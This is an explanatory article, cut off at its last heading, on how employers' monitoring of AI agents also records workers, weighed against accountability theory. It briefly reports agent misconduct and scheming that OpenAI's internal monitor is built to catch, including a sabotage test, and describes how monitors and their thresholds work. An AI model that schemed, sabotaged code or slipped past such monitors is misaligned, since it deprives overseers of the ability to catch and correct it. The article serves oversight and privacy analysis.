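# Human oversight and workplace monitoring of AI agents: how workers can inspect, challenge and limit the monitoring

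## Why monitoring an AI agent also means monitoring people

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser, a code editor or company software. An agent asked to repair a bug or settle a small insurance claim works by itself, looking things up, filling in forms, running programs, checking the result and trying again, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. At work, the employer usually connects the agent to systems that staff already use, and a worker, called the agent's operator, starts it, tells it what to do and deals with the results.

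Employers keep records of what their agents do, and engineers call the record of one session a trace. It contains the operator's instructions, the reasoning text the model writes as it works toward an answer, the tool calls (requests to other programs, such as a search or a payment), the outputs, and any approval a person gave. *A²E* (2026), a paper on software for auditing agents, describes a system that divides a run into "spans", each covering one operation. It links each span to the operation that triggered it, so a reader can trace a payment back to the step that led to it.

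Employers that run agents all day have too many traces to read by hand, so they use a monitor, a program (often another AI model) that reads the traces and flags or summarises what it finds. The checkers are the people who run the monitor or act on its findings. They include security staff, managers and sometimes an outside vendor.

These tools exist to monitor software, but they also record people, because an agent works on someone's instructions, often under someone's login, and may wait for someone's approval. Attribution, which means linking a trace, a flag or a cost to a named worker, is the only further step needed to turn a record of the agent into a record of that person's working day.

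### Why employers want the record

The simplest reason to monitor AI agents is that they make mistakes when nobody is watching. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan (2024) points out that people who use an agent may know little about what it is doing, and that harm may become recognisable only long afterwards. Chan therefore calls for activity logs as well as live monitoring. Human oversight, meaning people's ability to understand, correct and stop an AI system, depends heavily on such records once nobody approves each step. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue that when the user stops watching, the work of checking moves into the permissions, logs and reviews around the agent.

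Security teams that monitor an agent may also need to record what its operator types. A log of an agent's last request to another program may omit the prompt behind it, according to *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, written by Levine, Lejeail and Mooney for Datadog, which sells monitoring software. An investigator needs that prompt to tell whether an attacker planted an instruction or an employee typed it. Monitoring can produce large logs, such as the software company Elastic's record of over 13 million tool calls by coding agents on more than 1,100 machines. Some security teams also search staff computers for agents that nobody approved. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which presents a detector of this kind, states that such a tool monitors employees.

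Cost is another reason that monitoring agents leads to monitoring people. Some AI vendors now charge by the token, the small unit of text that a model reads or writes, and 404 Media's *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here* describes leaked audio in which the consulting firm Accenture worries about staff using tokens to turn PDFs into slides. Such costs are easy to trace to individual workers. The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* reports that a single Meta employee built a ranking that covered more than 85,000 colleagues, some of whom left agents running for hours to raise their numbers.

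The law sometimes demands records too. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logging in the systems it classes as high-risk, and regulators in 12 US states are piloting a tool for assessing how insurers use AI, as PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work* reports. (Some companies record staff for the opposite purpose, to teach agents how people use computers, as Carolan (2026), in *Meta's Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor*, describes.)

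### One claim and its trace

In a hypothetical case, Ines handles home-insurance claims with an agent provided by her employer. The agent reads each new claim, looks up the policy, compares the photographs with the description and drafts a decision. Ines corrects the draft and approves it, or sends it back.

Real insurers work in much the same way. Allianz uses seven agents in Australia to process small claims for food spoiled in power cuts. According to Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing*, the last agent summarises the others' decisions, and a person then decides on payment. Allianz is also developing systems with the AI company Anthropic that log every decision, rationale and data source.

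One morning Ines's agent drafts a refusal of a €1,840 claim for a kitchen floor ruined by water, citing an exclusion for gradual leaks. Ines changes the draft because a pipe burst, which the policy covers. She approves the payment 44 seconds after opening the draft. The trace now contains these entries alongside the agent's own searches and drafts.

| Entry in the trace | What a checker learns about the agent | What a checker learns about Ines |
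|---|---|---|
| Instruction: "Exclusions first, and keep the letter short, I have eleven more before lunch" | The task it received | Her workload and how she organises it |
| Correction: "gradual leak" becomes "burst pipe", refusal becomes payment | It misread the plumber's report | Her judgement, and how often she overrules the draft |
| Draft opened 10:42:07, approved 10:42:51 | A person approved the payment before it went out | An apparent reading time of 44 seconds |
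| Remark: "Sorry, slow today, migraine again" | Nothing | Something about her health |

People type to an agent much as they would talk to a colleague at the next desk, so its log may include a remark about a migraine. That remark is the easiest entry to object to, because no checker needs to know about it.

The approval time is the more dangerous entry because it looks like a measure of how careful Ines was. She had phoned the claimant the day before and read the plumber's report on paper, but neither is in the trace because neither passed through the agent. A monitor set to flag approvals of under a minute will flag this one, and a manager who sees forty such flags beside Ines's name may conclude that she approves claims without checking them. Her corrections are just as easy to misread, because her edits are on file but few of her reasons for them are. A high rate of overruling the agent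 might mean that the agent is bad at water damage, that Ines is unusually careful, or that she dislikes the agent.

### Whose work the records describe

Ines appears in the record because she operates the agent. Operators at least know that there is an agent, and they wrote part of the trace themselves, but they may not know who else reads it. Shi and DiFranzo warn that detailed logs can expose workers' actions and private records to developers or auditors who don't need them.

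Reviewers approve what an agent proposes, and employers can measure their approvals. Ines is a reviewer whenever she signs off a draft, but many reviewers never instruct the agent. Suppose her colleague Tomas must approve every payment over €5,000 and sees only a summary. The record of his work may contain only a time and a yes or no.

Employers measured reviewers this way before agents arrived. Debbie Day, a former medical director at the US health insurer Cigna, told reporters that the company logged how long its doctors spent on each case. According to a 2024 article that the physicians' campaign group PNHP republished, the dashboards listed four minutes for a prior authorisation, the insurer's advance approval of a treatment. Day recalled medical directors writing to her, "We can't do these cases in four minutes." She also alleged that speed affected raises and bonuses. Cigna said it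 did not use the scores to track individual doctors, according to the trade magazine Managed Healthcare Executive.

Automation makes such timings harder to interpret. According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, software processed 49.7% of claims in German pet insurance from start to finish in 2025, and uncertain cases went to human experts. Reviewers who receive only the claims that software could not settle will probably look slower than they did a year earlier, even if they have become better at the job.

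The last group is workers whose own work an agent or a monitor evaluates, but who neither direct an agent nor approve its output. Petra takes calls in the same claims department. While preparing Ines's draft, the agent compares Petra's call notes with the claim form and marks them incomplete. Petra may never learn of this. Shi and DiFranzo observe that people in this position often have no access to the agent or its trace, and that without notice and some way to identify the action, they cannot even find the process for contesting it.

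### Algorithmic management

Petra's situation is the closest to algorithmic management, which workplace researchers have studied for a decade. Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, direct, monitor or evaluate work. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues introduced the term in *Working with Machines* (2015), a study of the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft. They interviewed 21 drivers and 12 passengers, and read drivers' forum posts and the companies' announcements.

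The apps did much of what a supervisor would do. They matched drivers with passengers, gave a driver 15 seconds to accept a request, showed on a map where fares had risen, and tracked passenger ratings and the share of requests each driver accepted. Drivers with low scores risked losing access to the platform.

Lee and colleagues found that drivers cooperated more readily when an assignment made sense to them. One driver rejected a request from more than ten minutes away as a system error, because other cars appeared to be waiting close to the passenger. Another was willing to drive 17 miles to a pick-up because so few drivers were out that the request was plausible. The app did not explain either assignment, and drivers used online forums to work out together how the software behaved.

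Uber and Lyft built their software to manage drivers, but Ines's employer set up its records to keep an agent under control. The employer starts managing Ines with them only later, when somebody finds a new use for the data, so she may end up monitored without anyone having decided to monitor her. The rules and research on algorithmic management are still the closest guide, though it is less clear that they cover monitoring that began for another reason.

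### Inspect, challenge, limit

Much depends on whether all these workers can inspect the monitoring. Ines would need to be able to read her own traces, know what the monitor looks for, and see which flags include her name and who has opened them. Petra would first need to be told that an agent had assessed her notes.

Ines would also want to challenge the finding by explaining the 44 seconds to someone with the authority to withdraw the flag, before it appears in her appraisal. Researchers call this contestability, meaning that the people a system affects can dispute its workings or results and have them changed, so a feedback form that nobody has to answer would not be enough.

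Another question is whether workers can limit the monitoring. A limit might keep private remarks out of the trace, require traces to be deleted after a fixed period, or stop a manager from using security data in a performance review. The last is an example of purpose limitation, the rule that an organisation may not reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected them for.

Workers' abilities to inspect, challenge and limit monitoring depend on one another. Ines cannot dispute a flag she has never seen. But even if she could see and dispute everything, without limits on the monitoring she might still be watched all day and have the extra work of defending herself.

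Public documents about AI agents describe how actions are recorded far more often than how people can challenge them. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers, technical documents and other public sources, and found that 37 clearly described logging or traces. Only one clearly described a way to challenge an action, and it was a general work on designing contestable AI that did not involve a running agent. The count covers only what the documents disclose, so companies may have unpublished appeal procedures. It also relies on the judgement of one main coder, but coding errors would not easily explain so wide a gap.

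### Protection and surveillance

Cigna's dashboards pressed doctors for time, but the monitoring also had a legitimate use. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal company documents that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months through a system that flagged mismatches between diagnoses and treatments. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case, or roughly a hundred hours in total. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", rejected the description of doctors denying claims without examining them, and said it had built the system to speed up payment. Without the counts and timings, outsiders would have had a much harder time testing whether doctors had reviewed the claims they signed.

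Records can protect workers as well. If the agent paid out a claim that Ines had refused, the trace would be her best evidence.

Records kept for good reasons are also put to other uses. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Of the respondents, 74% said their organisations kept records to monitor or improve the system's performance, and 47% reported records used to monitor or improve staff performance. Only 18% agreed that reuse of the data was a concern. The sample came from an online panel and described algorithmic systems in general, so the figures are a rough guide to AI agents.

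The benefit of watching staff more closely is also doubtful. Scientific American quotes the researcher König, whose 2025 review found little evidence that electronic monitoring improves performance. An employer with a strong case for recording its agent may still have a weak case for using the same record to grade Ines.

Surveillance can also make records less accurate. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 23 respondents had seen employees resist or evade record-keeping, and one described people altering data in bulk to meet their targets and changing it back after the audit. Ines could learn to wait two minutes before clicking "approve", or to make her corrections in a separate, unmonitored document. The employer would then know less about its agent's mistakes than before.

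Better design can resolve some of the conflict. Chan suggests confining close monitoring to high-stakes uses, or logging that an agent used a tool without storing the exact inputs and outputs. Shi and DiFranzo want restricted access, retention rules, and a way to extract only the evidence that a dispute requires. A security team investigating an attack might then see Ines's instructions, while her manager would not. But these measures don't resolve the conflict over the 44 seconds. A claimant whom Ines had wrongly refused would want to know whether she had really read the file, and finding out requires looking closely at how Ines works.

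## What agent monitoring records: system documents and designs

The steps between Ines's click on "approve" and the flag her manager eventually sees are mostly automated. How much the manager learns about her depends on settings an administrator probably chose before she logged in. Vendors and researchers document those settings fairly well but write much less about what Ines can see.

### From a session to a file

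An agent's own log is the easiest record to collect, but it can have large gaps. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs a helper script. The log shows the command but not the files the script opened or the sites it contacted. The paper's own tool records network traffic and the requests that every program makes to the operating system. It runs the agent in an isolated virtual machine, so it captures only the agent's activity. An employer that used the same technique on a worker's laptop would also record the worker's own activity, such as reading email.

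Employers can also capture traffic at a gateway, a relay through which the agent's requests to its AI model pass. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared gateway records with the logs on developers' own machines over 93 days. The gateway recorded only 91 of 6,775 requests, because the rest ran under subscription logins that bypass it. In a separate test of 60 requests, the gateway's records and the agent's log differed on which model had done the work. A cost or failure recorded under a worker's name may therefore rest on incomplete records. The study covered one small deployment of 51 sessions, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

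Systems also often link actions to people at the time of recording, before anyone has decided to look at individuals. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system through which scientists run agents on shared computers. Each agent works under its user's login, so the audit trail lists jobs the agent submits as the user's. The designers had a good reason for this, because it prevents an agent from doing anything its user may not do. But someone reading only the audit trail cannot tell the user's actions from the agent's.

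Next, a monitor reads the trace while the agent is working or after it has finished. It may flag a single session as suspicious or summarise many sessions at once. A person then opens the flagged sessions or reads the summary, and decides what to do.

The employer may set different retention periods for the trace, the flag and the summary. If Ines's employer deletes her traces after thirty days but keeps the flags for two years, she may have no evidence left to dispute a flag.

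Some of this follows a 2024 proposal by Chan and co-authors for agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. With an identifier, a bank, for instance, could recognise that it was dealing with an agent, and which one. Real-time monitoring could hold back a payment above a set amount until the user had reviewed it. The team wanted the companies that run agents for users to collect the information, because those companies can already see all of an agent's inputs and outputs. Chan warned that whoever held the information could use it for excessive surveillance or sell it.

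In Chan's payment example, the alert goes to the person using the agent, but in two systems that AI companies described in 2026, the alerts and summaries go to other people.

### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

OpenAI monitors the coding agents its staff use. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor had been running for five months by March 2026 and had processed tens of millions of sessions. OpenAI built it with its GPT-5.4 Thinking model. The monitor covers the whole session, including the employee's messages, the agent's reasoning text, the tool calls and their results. It assigns a category and a severity within 30 minutes of the session's end, and it alerts staff to behaviour that seems to conflict with the user's intent or with the company's security and compliance rules.

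An agent that departs from its user's intent has failed the user, but a session may also break a compliance rule because of what the user asked the agent to do. In that case, an alert about the agent is also an alert about an employee.

No real session reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as an AI system that schemes coherently. About 1,000 sessions triggered a moderate alert, many of them from OpenAI staff who were provoking bad behaviour as a test. The company's Safety Oversight team and its Security Incident Response and Investigation team reviewed the alerts. Less than 0.1% of the traffic went unmonitored, mainly from custom or local setups, though 0.1% of twenty million sessions would be 20,000.

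The main privacy measure is that people see only the sessions the monitor flags. This protects employees from colleagues or managers who want to browse their sessions. But the software still reads everything, and the protection depends on where OpenAI sets the alert threshold.

An investigation into an agent's misconduct can end up finding fault with a person. OpenAI concluded that the wording of an agent's standing instructions, which developers had written for general use, had encouraged its misconduct. The company rewrote the instructions, and similar incidents became rarer but did not stop. In a claims department, the fault could lie in an instruction that Ines typed that morning.

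OpenAI also reports that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported through internal channels, and found others that might have gone unnoticed. This is good evidence that the monitor detects at least as much as staff do, but weaker evidence that it misses little, because employees report only what they notice, and the monitor may also miss misconduct that looks harmless to them. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet measure with confidence how many cases the monitor misses in real traffic. The monitor scored perfectly in a separate test in which an agent tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI considers that test easier than real use in several respects.

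OpenAI has published the monitor's existence and general rules, so employees can know about it. IT Brief UK does not mention any notice to employees whose sessions are flagged, or any way for them to see the flag or respond to it, though OpenAI may have an internal procedure for this. The only channel in the published account is for employees to report an agent to the teams that investigate.

### How a good monitor produces mostly false flags

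A flagged employee would also want to know how likely the flag is to be right. The number of alerts doesn't show this, and even a monitor's error rates can be misleading.

Suppose an employer's agents run one million sessions a year, and 100 of them involve a real violation. The monitor catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless sessions. Those sound like respectable figures, and they produce this result:

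| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violation | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No violation | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | about 5,090 | about 994,910 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 5,090 flags, only 90, or about 1.8%, point to real violations. Harmless sessions outnumber violations by almost ten thousand to one, so even a 0.5% false alarm rate produces far more false flags than true ones. Catching every violation would raise the share of correct flags only to 2%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false flags, and nearly half of all flags would then be correct.

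Attributing flags to individual operators makes the problem worse. Suppose the million sessions are split evenly among 2,000 operators, or 500 each. The average operator then gets 2.5 false flags a year. If false flags are random, about 160 operators will have none and about 80 will have six or more. A manager who sorted operators by number of flags would find those 80 near the top. In practice, false flags are probably concentrated among people who work in unusual ways, such as a claims handler who reads reports on paper.

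OpenAI's monitor must use a much stricter alert threshold than the one in this example. Even ten million sessions at a 0.5% false alarm rate would have produced 50,000 false alerts, while OpenAI reported about 1,000 moderate alerts in total. A stricter threshold normally misses more violations, and OpenAI cannot yet say how many its monitor misses.

Monitoring can raise fewer false alarms if it checks which service a program contacts as well as how the program behaves. *Detecting Shadow AI* tested ways of finding unapproved agents on staff computers, and included harmless programs that behaved exactly like agents but contacted a service unrelated to AI. Two rules that looked only at behaviour flagged all of these programs. The paper's own detector, which also checked the service, flagged none. The test used one workstation and twelve artificial agents, which is too few to estimate an error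 rate.

Better evidence usually requires collecting more of it. A monitor would not have flagged Ines's 44-second approval if its data had included her phone call to the claimant the day before, but her employer would have had to record her phone calls to get that data.

### Anthropic's smart reports

Anthropic sells a different kind of monitoring to employers whose staff use its AI system, Claude. Its smart reports, available only on the Claude Enterprise plan for large organisations, describe what a team does with Claude and what that costs. Anthropic launched a test version on 10 September 2026 (Anthropic, *Release notes*, 2026) and announced the general release on 28 October (Qazinform, *Using Claude at work?*).

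According to *Get started with smart reports*, Anthropic's guide to the test version, an administrator chooses a team, a period of up to 28 days, the products to cover and any extra questions. Claude then reads a sample of the team's sessions, sorts them by kind of work and assigns a cost to each kind. The administrator can click on a kind of work to open its sessions, which are ranked by cost and listed with a one-paragraph summary, a date and a type of output. Employers can also let team leaders run reports on their own groups.

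The feature is off until the employer's account owner turns it on. A separate setting, also off by default, controls whether names can be shown. While that setting is off, every session shows "User" in place of a name. Once it is on, sessions still show "User" until the person reading the report chooses to reveal the names, and the system logs each reveal. How much the logging deters people from revealing names depends on who reads the log, which the guide does not specify.

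Hiding names also works badly in small teams. If Ines is the only person on a four-person team who handles water damage, a summary about a burst pipe identifies her even if her name is hidden. The guide doesn't mention a minimum group size.

Employers cannot switch off two safeguards that Anthropic has built in for restricted topics. Administrators may not ask custom questions about these topics, and the report does not summarise any session that Claude identifies as involving them, though such sessions still count towards the totals. The restricted topics include union organising, collective bargaining, conversations among colleagues about pay or working conditions, health, race, religion, immigration status, political views, whistleblowing, harassment complaints, family life and feelings about a named person.

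This limit is substantial and more specific than a general promise to respect privacy. However, it depends on how well Claude recognises the topics, and the guide gives no error rate. Ines mentioned her migraine in the middle of a long session on claims. If Claude treats the session as involving health, there will be no summary, but if it treats the session as ordinary claims work, there will be one, and the published rules don't guarantee that it will omit the migraine.

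Each report also has an "inefficiencies" section, which gives the number and cost of sessions that were personal, off-topic or produced nothing usable. Readers see only the combined total and cannot open the sessions or read summaries of them. This protects individuals, but the total mixes very different cases, such as an employee who plans a holiday with Claude and one who gives up on a letter after five bad drafts.

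The guide tells employers that reports "should not be used for evaluating individual performance or making employment decisions", but it describes no technical barrier to enforce this once names are switched on. The report also lists the sessions that score highest on complexity, time saved and expertise required, which a manager could easily read as a ranking of the people who ran them. Infobae's *Anthropic revela que las empresas que usan Claude ya pueden leer los* (2026) describes a later version with a section on employees whose spending limits are holding them back. An administrator with billing rights can raise a limit from inside the report, but only in the view that shows names. Employees may well welcome the extra budget, which gives their employer a harmless reason to turn names on.

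Employers can also access these conversations outside smart reports. Anthropic's *Claude now works with more security and compliance tools* (2026) describes a connection that lets an employer's security and compliance teams retrieve the content of chats, uploaded files and projects. The connection launched with 28 outside tools and now supports more than 100. Anthropic presents the restricted topics as a safeguard within smart reports, so they presumably do not limit what a security team can retrieve through this connection.

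The people whose sessions Claude samples see very little of this. According to Anthropic's *Giving admins more visibility and control over Claude spend*, they get notices when they reach 75% and 95% of a spending threshold and can ask for more. The guide to smart reports explains how administrators create, share and delete a report, but it mentions no notice to the employees whose sessions went into one, and no page where they can check how Claude classified their work. An administrator could share the report with the whole team, but then everyone would read summaries of everyone else's sessions.

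### The Austrian objection

On 6 November 2026 the Austrian trade union federation ÖGB, which represents about 1.2 million workers, publicly objected to smart reports. In ÖGB's *Künstliche Intelligenz darf unterstützen, aber nicht ausspionieren* (2026), its digitalisation expert Sebastian Klocker warned that employers could use such tools to monitor and rate their staff. He added that if a company gives assurances that a system is not meant for checking on individuals, that is a reason to look more closely. The technology site Futurism similarly criticised the feature as a way for bosses to watch employees, according to Infobae.

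Anthropic's guide presents the reports as a way to measure use and plan spending. It does not discuss surveillance, but parts of it are relevant to what the federation wants.

ÖGB demands that AI should not permanently monitor workers' performance and behaviour. With Anthropic's reports, whether monitoring becomes permanent is up to the employer. Claude reads a sample of sessions, names are off by default and each report covers at most 28 days. But about 13 reports would cover a team for a whole year, and Anthropic's free allowance is ten a month.

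The federation also wants employers to inform and involve works councils, the bodies that employees elect to represent them, before introducing any AI system. The guide does not cover this, and works councils' rights depend on national law. As a vendor, Anthropic cannot run its customers' consultations, but it could have put a reminder beside the switch that turns names on.

The third demand is that workers should know what data their employer collects and evaluates about them, and why. The objection seems strongest here. Ines could learn from the public guide what smart reports can do, but not whether her employer uses them, whether names are turned on, or whether anyone has revealed hers. Smart reports draw on conversations that have already taken place, so unlike Meta's programme for recording how its staff use their computers, they need no new tracking software that employees might notice.

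### Opt-in traces and a notice on the screen

Thareja and colleagues designed PegasusAI Studio, the system for scientists, to keep the text of prompts and replies and the details of tool calls out of the central trace store unless the user agrees to their collection. Studio always records how many tokens each person used, how long tool calls took and which model replied, and administrators can see use and cost per user. It also records whether a failed job later succeeded and whether the user had asked the assistant for help.

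New users make this choice during a guided tour, where neither answer is preselected, and they can change it later in the settings. The tour ends with a notice that lists everything Studio records. If the software cannot read the setting, it assumes the user has refused. Each piece of a trace also carries a consent marker, and the central collector strips the content from any piece that arrives without one. This prevents a program running with out-of-date settings from leaking the text of a user who has just withdrawn consent.

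Ines would get much of what she needs from this arrangement. Her remark about the migraine would reach the central store only if she opted in, and she would have a plain list of what data does. But timings and counts, such as the 44 seconds, are the kind of data that Studio collects from everybody. Scientists on a shared research computer are freer to refuse than most employees. Ines may feel that she has to agree if her manager can see who has opted out.

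The detector in *Detecting Shadow AI* checks each computer every hour for signs of an unapproved agent, without asking the user's permission. It reads no content and blocks nothing. When it finds an agent, it shows a notice that the user must acknowledge, and it records the acknowledgement. The user therefore learns of the finding when it is made, whereas the published accounts of OpenAI's monitor and Anthropic's smart reports include no such commitment. But the recorded acknowledgement also gives the employer proof that the user knew.

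### Minimum groups, and how two totals give a person away

Hou and colleagues want to use traces for coaching. In one of their examples, a senior engineer fixes a type of bug in two or three requests to an agent, while a junior engineer needs nine on average and abandons three attempts. Advice on writing better instructions might help the junior engineer a great deal, but the same numbers would be damaging in an appraisal.

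Hou and colleagues therefore propose several defaults. Developers would opt in and could withdraw, and employers would delete raw transcripts after a limited time. Developers would receive the coaching, while managers would see only group figures. No figure would cover a group small enough to identify one person, and an explicit rule would forbid using the data to rank individuals. The paper describes a prototype and does not suggest a minimum group size or a retention period. Hou and colleagues have not tested whether employers would keep to the rules.

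An administrator can also get round a minimum group size by comparing reports from before and after someone joins a team. For example, a tool might refuse to report on fewer than five people. An administrator asks it for the "inefficiencies" of an eight-person team over the past four weeks, and gets 21 sessions costing €64. Ines then joins the team, and her past sessions are added to its record. A second request for the same four weeks returns 33 sessions costing €101, which shows that Ines had 12 of these sessions, costing €37.

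Subtracting one total from the other gives 12 sessions and €37, all of them hers. Neither total included names, and both groups were well above the minimum size. The administrator could have learned this unintentionally, because a one-person change in a team between two reports is enough to reveal the figure.

Subtracting one total from the other gives an exact answer only if both count every session over the same period. If they cover different weeks, changes in the colleagues' own use make the result less accurate. Smart reports use a sample, which should also make it less accurate, although the guide does not present sampling as a privacy measure. To prevent the subtraction, a designer could fix the groups in advance and refuse overlapping requests, or add a small random error to each total.

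### Traces for debugging and traces for disputes

Most of these records are meant for repairing or managing a system, and even an excellent record of this kind can be nearly useless in a dispute. Shi and DiFranzo found this pattern in many of the 63 public documents they examined. A log may show that an agent sent a message, but not which request authorised the recipient, which company rule allowed the message or who can retract it. Developers can use such a log to reproduce a fault, but a person harmed by the message would learn only that it was sent.

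Controls that act on a trace were nearly as rare as ways to challenge one. Shi and DiFranzo found a clearly placed checkpoint, meaning a pause for review before a consequential action, in 6 of the 63 documents. Four clearly described a checker independent of the agent, and two clearly described a way to undo an action's effects. Many more mentioned such controls in general terms. Twenty-eight documents had a partial way to challenge an action, such as a feedback form with no review behind it.

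The shortage of independent checkers can make a flag harder to dispute. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a checker can share the agent's blind spots when both use the same model and information. An OpenAI model reads the sessions of OpenAI's agents, and Claude summarises sessions with Claude. If Ines says the agent misread the plumber's report, and the monitor misreads it in the same way, her correction will look wrong. She would need a person to check the report itself.

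Keeping everything would expose workers further without closing the gap. Shi and DiFranzo suggest making several limited views of one record, all tied to the same identifier for the action, so that a later explanation cannot depart from what happened. Developers would see the technical detail, and auditors would see the permissions and the versions of the rules in force. Petra, whose call notes the agent marked as incomplete, would see only what the agent did to her notes, on whose authority, which department is responsible and how to get the mark removed.

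## Theories of accountability and contestability

The person who opens the plumber's report to settle Ines's dispute over the monitor's findings may be careless or reluctant to overrule the monitor, so someone should check their work too. Employers face the same problem. They run a monitor because they do not fully trust the agent, ask security staff to read the flags because they do not fully trust the monitor, and log which sessions the staff open because they do not fully trust the staff, so someone then has to read that log.

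### Where the checking stops

The question of who oversees the overseers is old. In Plato's *Republic*, a character calls it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. About five centuries later, the Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards that a husband sets over his wife. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Hurwicz (2007) found Plato too trusting and Juvenal too gloomy.

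Hurwicz uses the term "true game" for a game that includes both the moves the rules permit and the forbidden moves people can still make. Enforcement succeeds when the forbidden moves are less attractive than the permitted ones. For example, Anthropic advises against using smart reports to evaluate individuals, and the temptation to do so anyway depends on whether anyone would notice and what the consequences would be.

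If every guard needs another guard above them, there soon aren't enough guards, but some rules need no human guard. Hurwicz mentions parking lots with devices that slash the tyres of drivers who leave by the wrong exit. Software that deletes traces after thirty days works in much the same way, provided nobody can secretly change the setting.

Some people follow the rules because they believe in them. Hurwicz calls such people "intervenors" when they have the power or standing to make others behave, and he thinks they exist but are rare. Without them, elections may keep officials in line, because a supervisor whom voters can dismiss has a reason to watch a corrupt official. Ambition can help too. Hurwicz describes an agency whose staff took bribes and gave a share to their supervisors, who gave a share to theirs. Higher judicial officials ended the scheme with a sting operation, probably because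 doing so advanced their own careers.

Guards can also watch one another in a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. In Ines's company, security staff could watch the agents, an internal auditor could check which sessions the security staff open, and the works council could check the auditor. The works council would need confidential records to do this, and the security staff could check that it handled them properly.

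As Hurwicz himself says, the circle works if watching makes people truthful. Each guard must understand what they see and be able to act on it. The guards must also not collude, though three people who watch each other are well placed to do so. The same employer pays the security staff and the auditor and sets their priorities. If that employer breaks the rules, the works council may be the only guard with a reason to object.

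A circle of guards also protects only what its members agree to guard. If they are guarding the company's data, all three can do their jobs perfectly while a manager ranks claims handlers by approval time. Elections apply only partly here, since Ines and her colleagues can vote out members of the works council but not the manager who reads the flags.

Employers may add a second AI monitor to check the first because it costs less than adding a person. If each monitor misses one violation in ten, together they miss one in a hundred when their mistakes are independent, but still one in ten when they share a model and miss the same cases.

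### Distrust as a design principle

The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that citizens can trust a democracy because its institutions assume that officials may not deserve trust. This is why democracies have fixed terms of office, courts and separate powers. In his work on making human oversight of AI effective, Johann Laux draws on this argument and recommends the same "institutionalised distrust" towards the people who oversee AI.

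In Laux's terms, Ines is a first-degree overseer because she can change the agent's decision before it takes effect. The manager who reviews her approvals afterwards is a second-degree overseer. Either can fail through lack of skill or bad incentives. Hurwicz's remedies deal mostly with incentives, and rewards and punishments do little about a manager who sincerely believes that nobody can check a claim in 44 seconds.

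Laux proposes six principles. Whoever sets up oversight should justify it, ideally with evidence that it works. Overseers should rotate, groups should make the decisions, and no single body should hold too much power. People should be able to appeal, and the oversight should be transparent, including about any AI it uses. Under these principles, Ines's employer would have to test whether approvals made in under a minute contain more errors before relying on the rule. A panel would decide disputed flags, and Ines would learn that an AI model had raised hers.

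The principles can conflict, as Laux acknowledges. Rotation makes it harder for anyone to win a reviewer over, but a reviewer who moves on every six months may never learn how water-damage claims work. A second reviewer may discourage favouritism, but Laux argues that two people are almost always too few for their combined judgement to be better than one person's.

Laux wrote mainly about public bodies, so the argument is weaker for Ines. A private employer appoints its own overseers and can dissolve the panel when its decisions become inconvenient, unless a law or collective agreement prevents it.

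### Who answers to whom

A panel that reviews flags may not make anyone accountable. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be one person, such as a manager, or a body such as a court.

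A single flag can involve two of these relationships, with Ines accountable for her 44 seconds and the employer accountable for the monitor that timed her.

| Element | Ines answers for the approval | The employer answers for the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Ines | The employer |
| Forum | Her manager | Ines at first, then the works council, a regulator or a court |
| Obligation | Her employment contract | A law, a collective agreement or the employer's own policy, if one exists |
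| Explanation | Why she approved the payment so quickly | Why the limit is one minute, and who has seen the flag |
| Questions | What did she read before she opened the draft? | How often do reviewers find such flags to be wrong? |
| Judgement | She was careful or careless | The flag was justified or unjustified |
| Possible consequences | A warning, a lower rating, a smaller bonus | Withdrawal of the flag, a new rule, compensation |

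Almost any workplace already has everything in the middle column, because employees answer to managers. The elements in the right-hand column take effort to create, and if one is missing, the rest can be useless. For example, if Ines may ask questions but nobody has to reply, the employer is not accountable to her in Bovens's sense.

Bovens also distinguishes accountability from publishing information and from prior consultation. Publishing information, such as a web page about the monitor, is not enough because no particular forum has to examine it. Consultation before the employer introduces the monitor is not enough either, because accountability concerns conduct that has already happened. A works council that gave its opinion beforehand still needs a way to question the results. Shi and DiFranzo write that, for AI agents, a log may serve as evidence in such a procedure but cannot stand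 in for it.

Bovens is more flexible about consequences. An ombudsman usually cannot enforce a recommendation, but parliament can put pressure on the minister responsible. Similarly, a staff representative who cannot delete a flag might still hold the employer to account if the works council or a court would act on the representative's findings.

It can be hard to identify the actor. A vendor trained the model behind the monitor, an administrator chose the one-minute limit, a security analyst passed on the flag, and a manager copied it into an appraisal. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can hold responsible the whole organisation, its head, any member on behalf of the rest, or each person for their own part. Bovens considers the last of these the fairest way to assign blame, but outsiders often cannot find out who did what. For Ines, the practical option is to hold the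 employer responsible as an organisation. She should not have to work out which of the four parties caused a wrong flag before anyone will withdraw it.

### Rights to contest a decision

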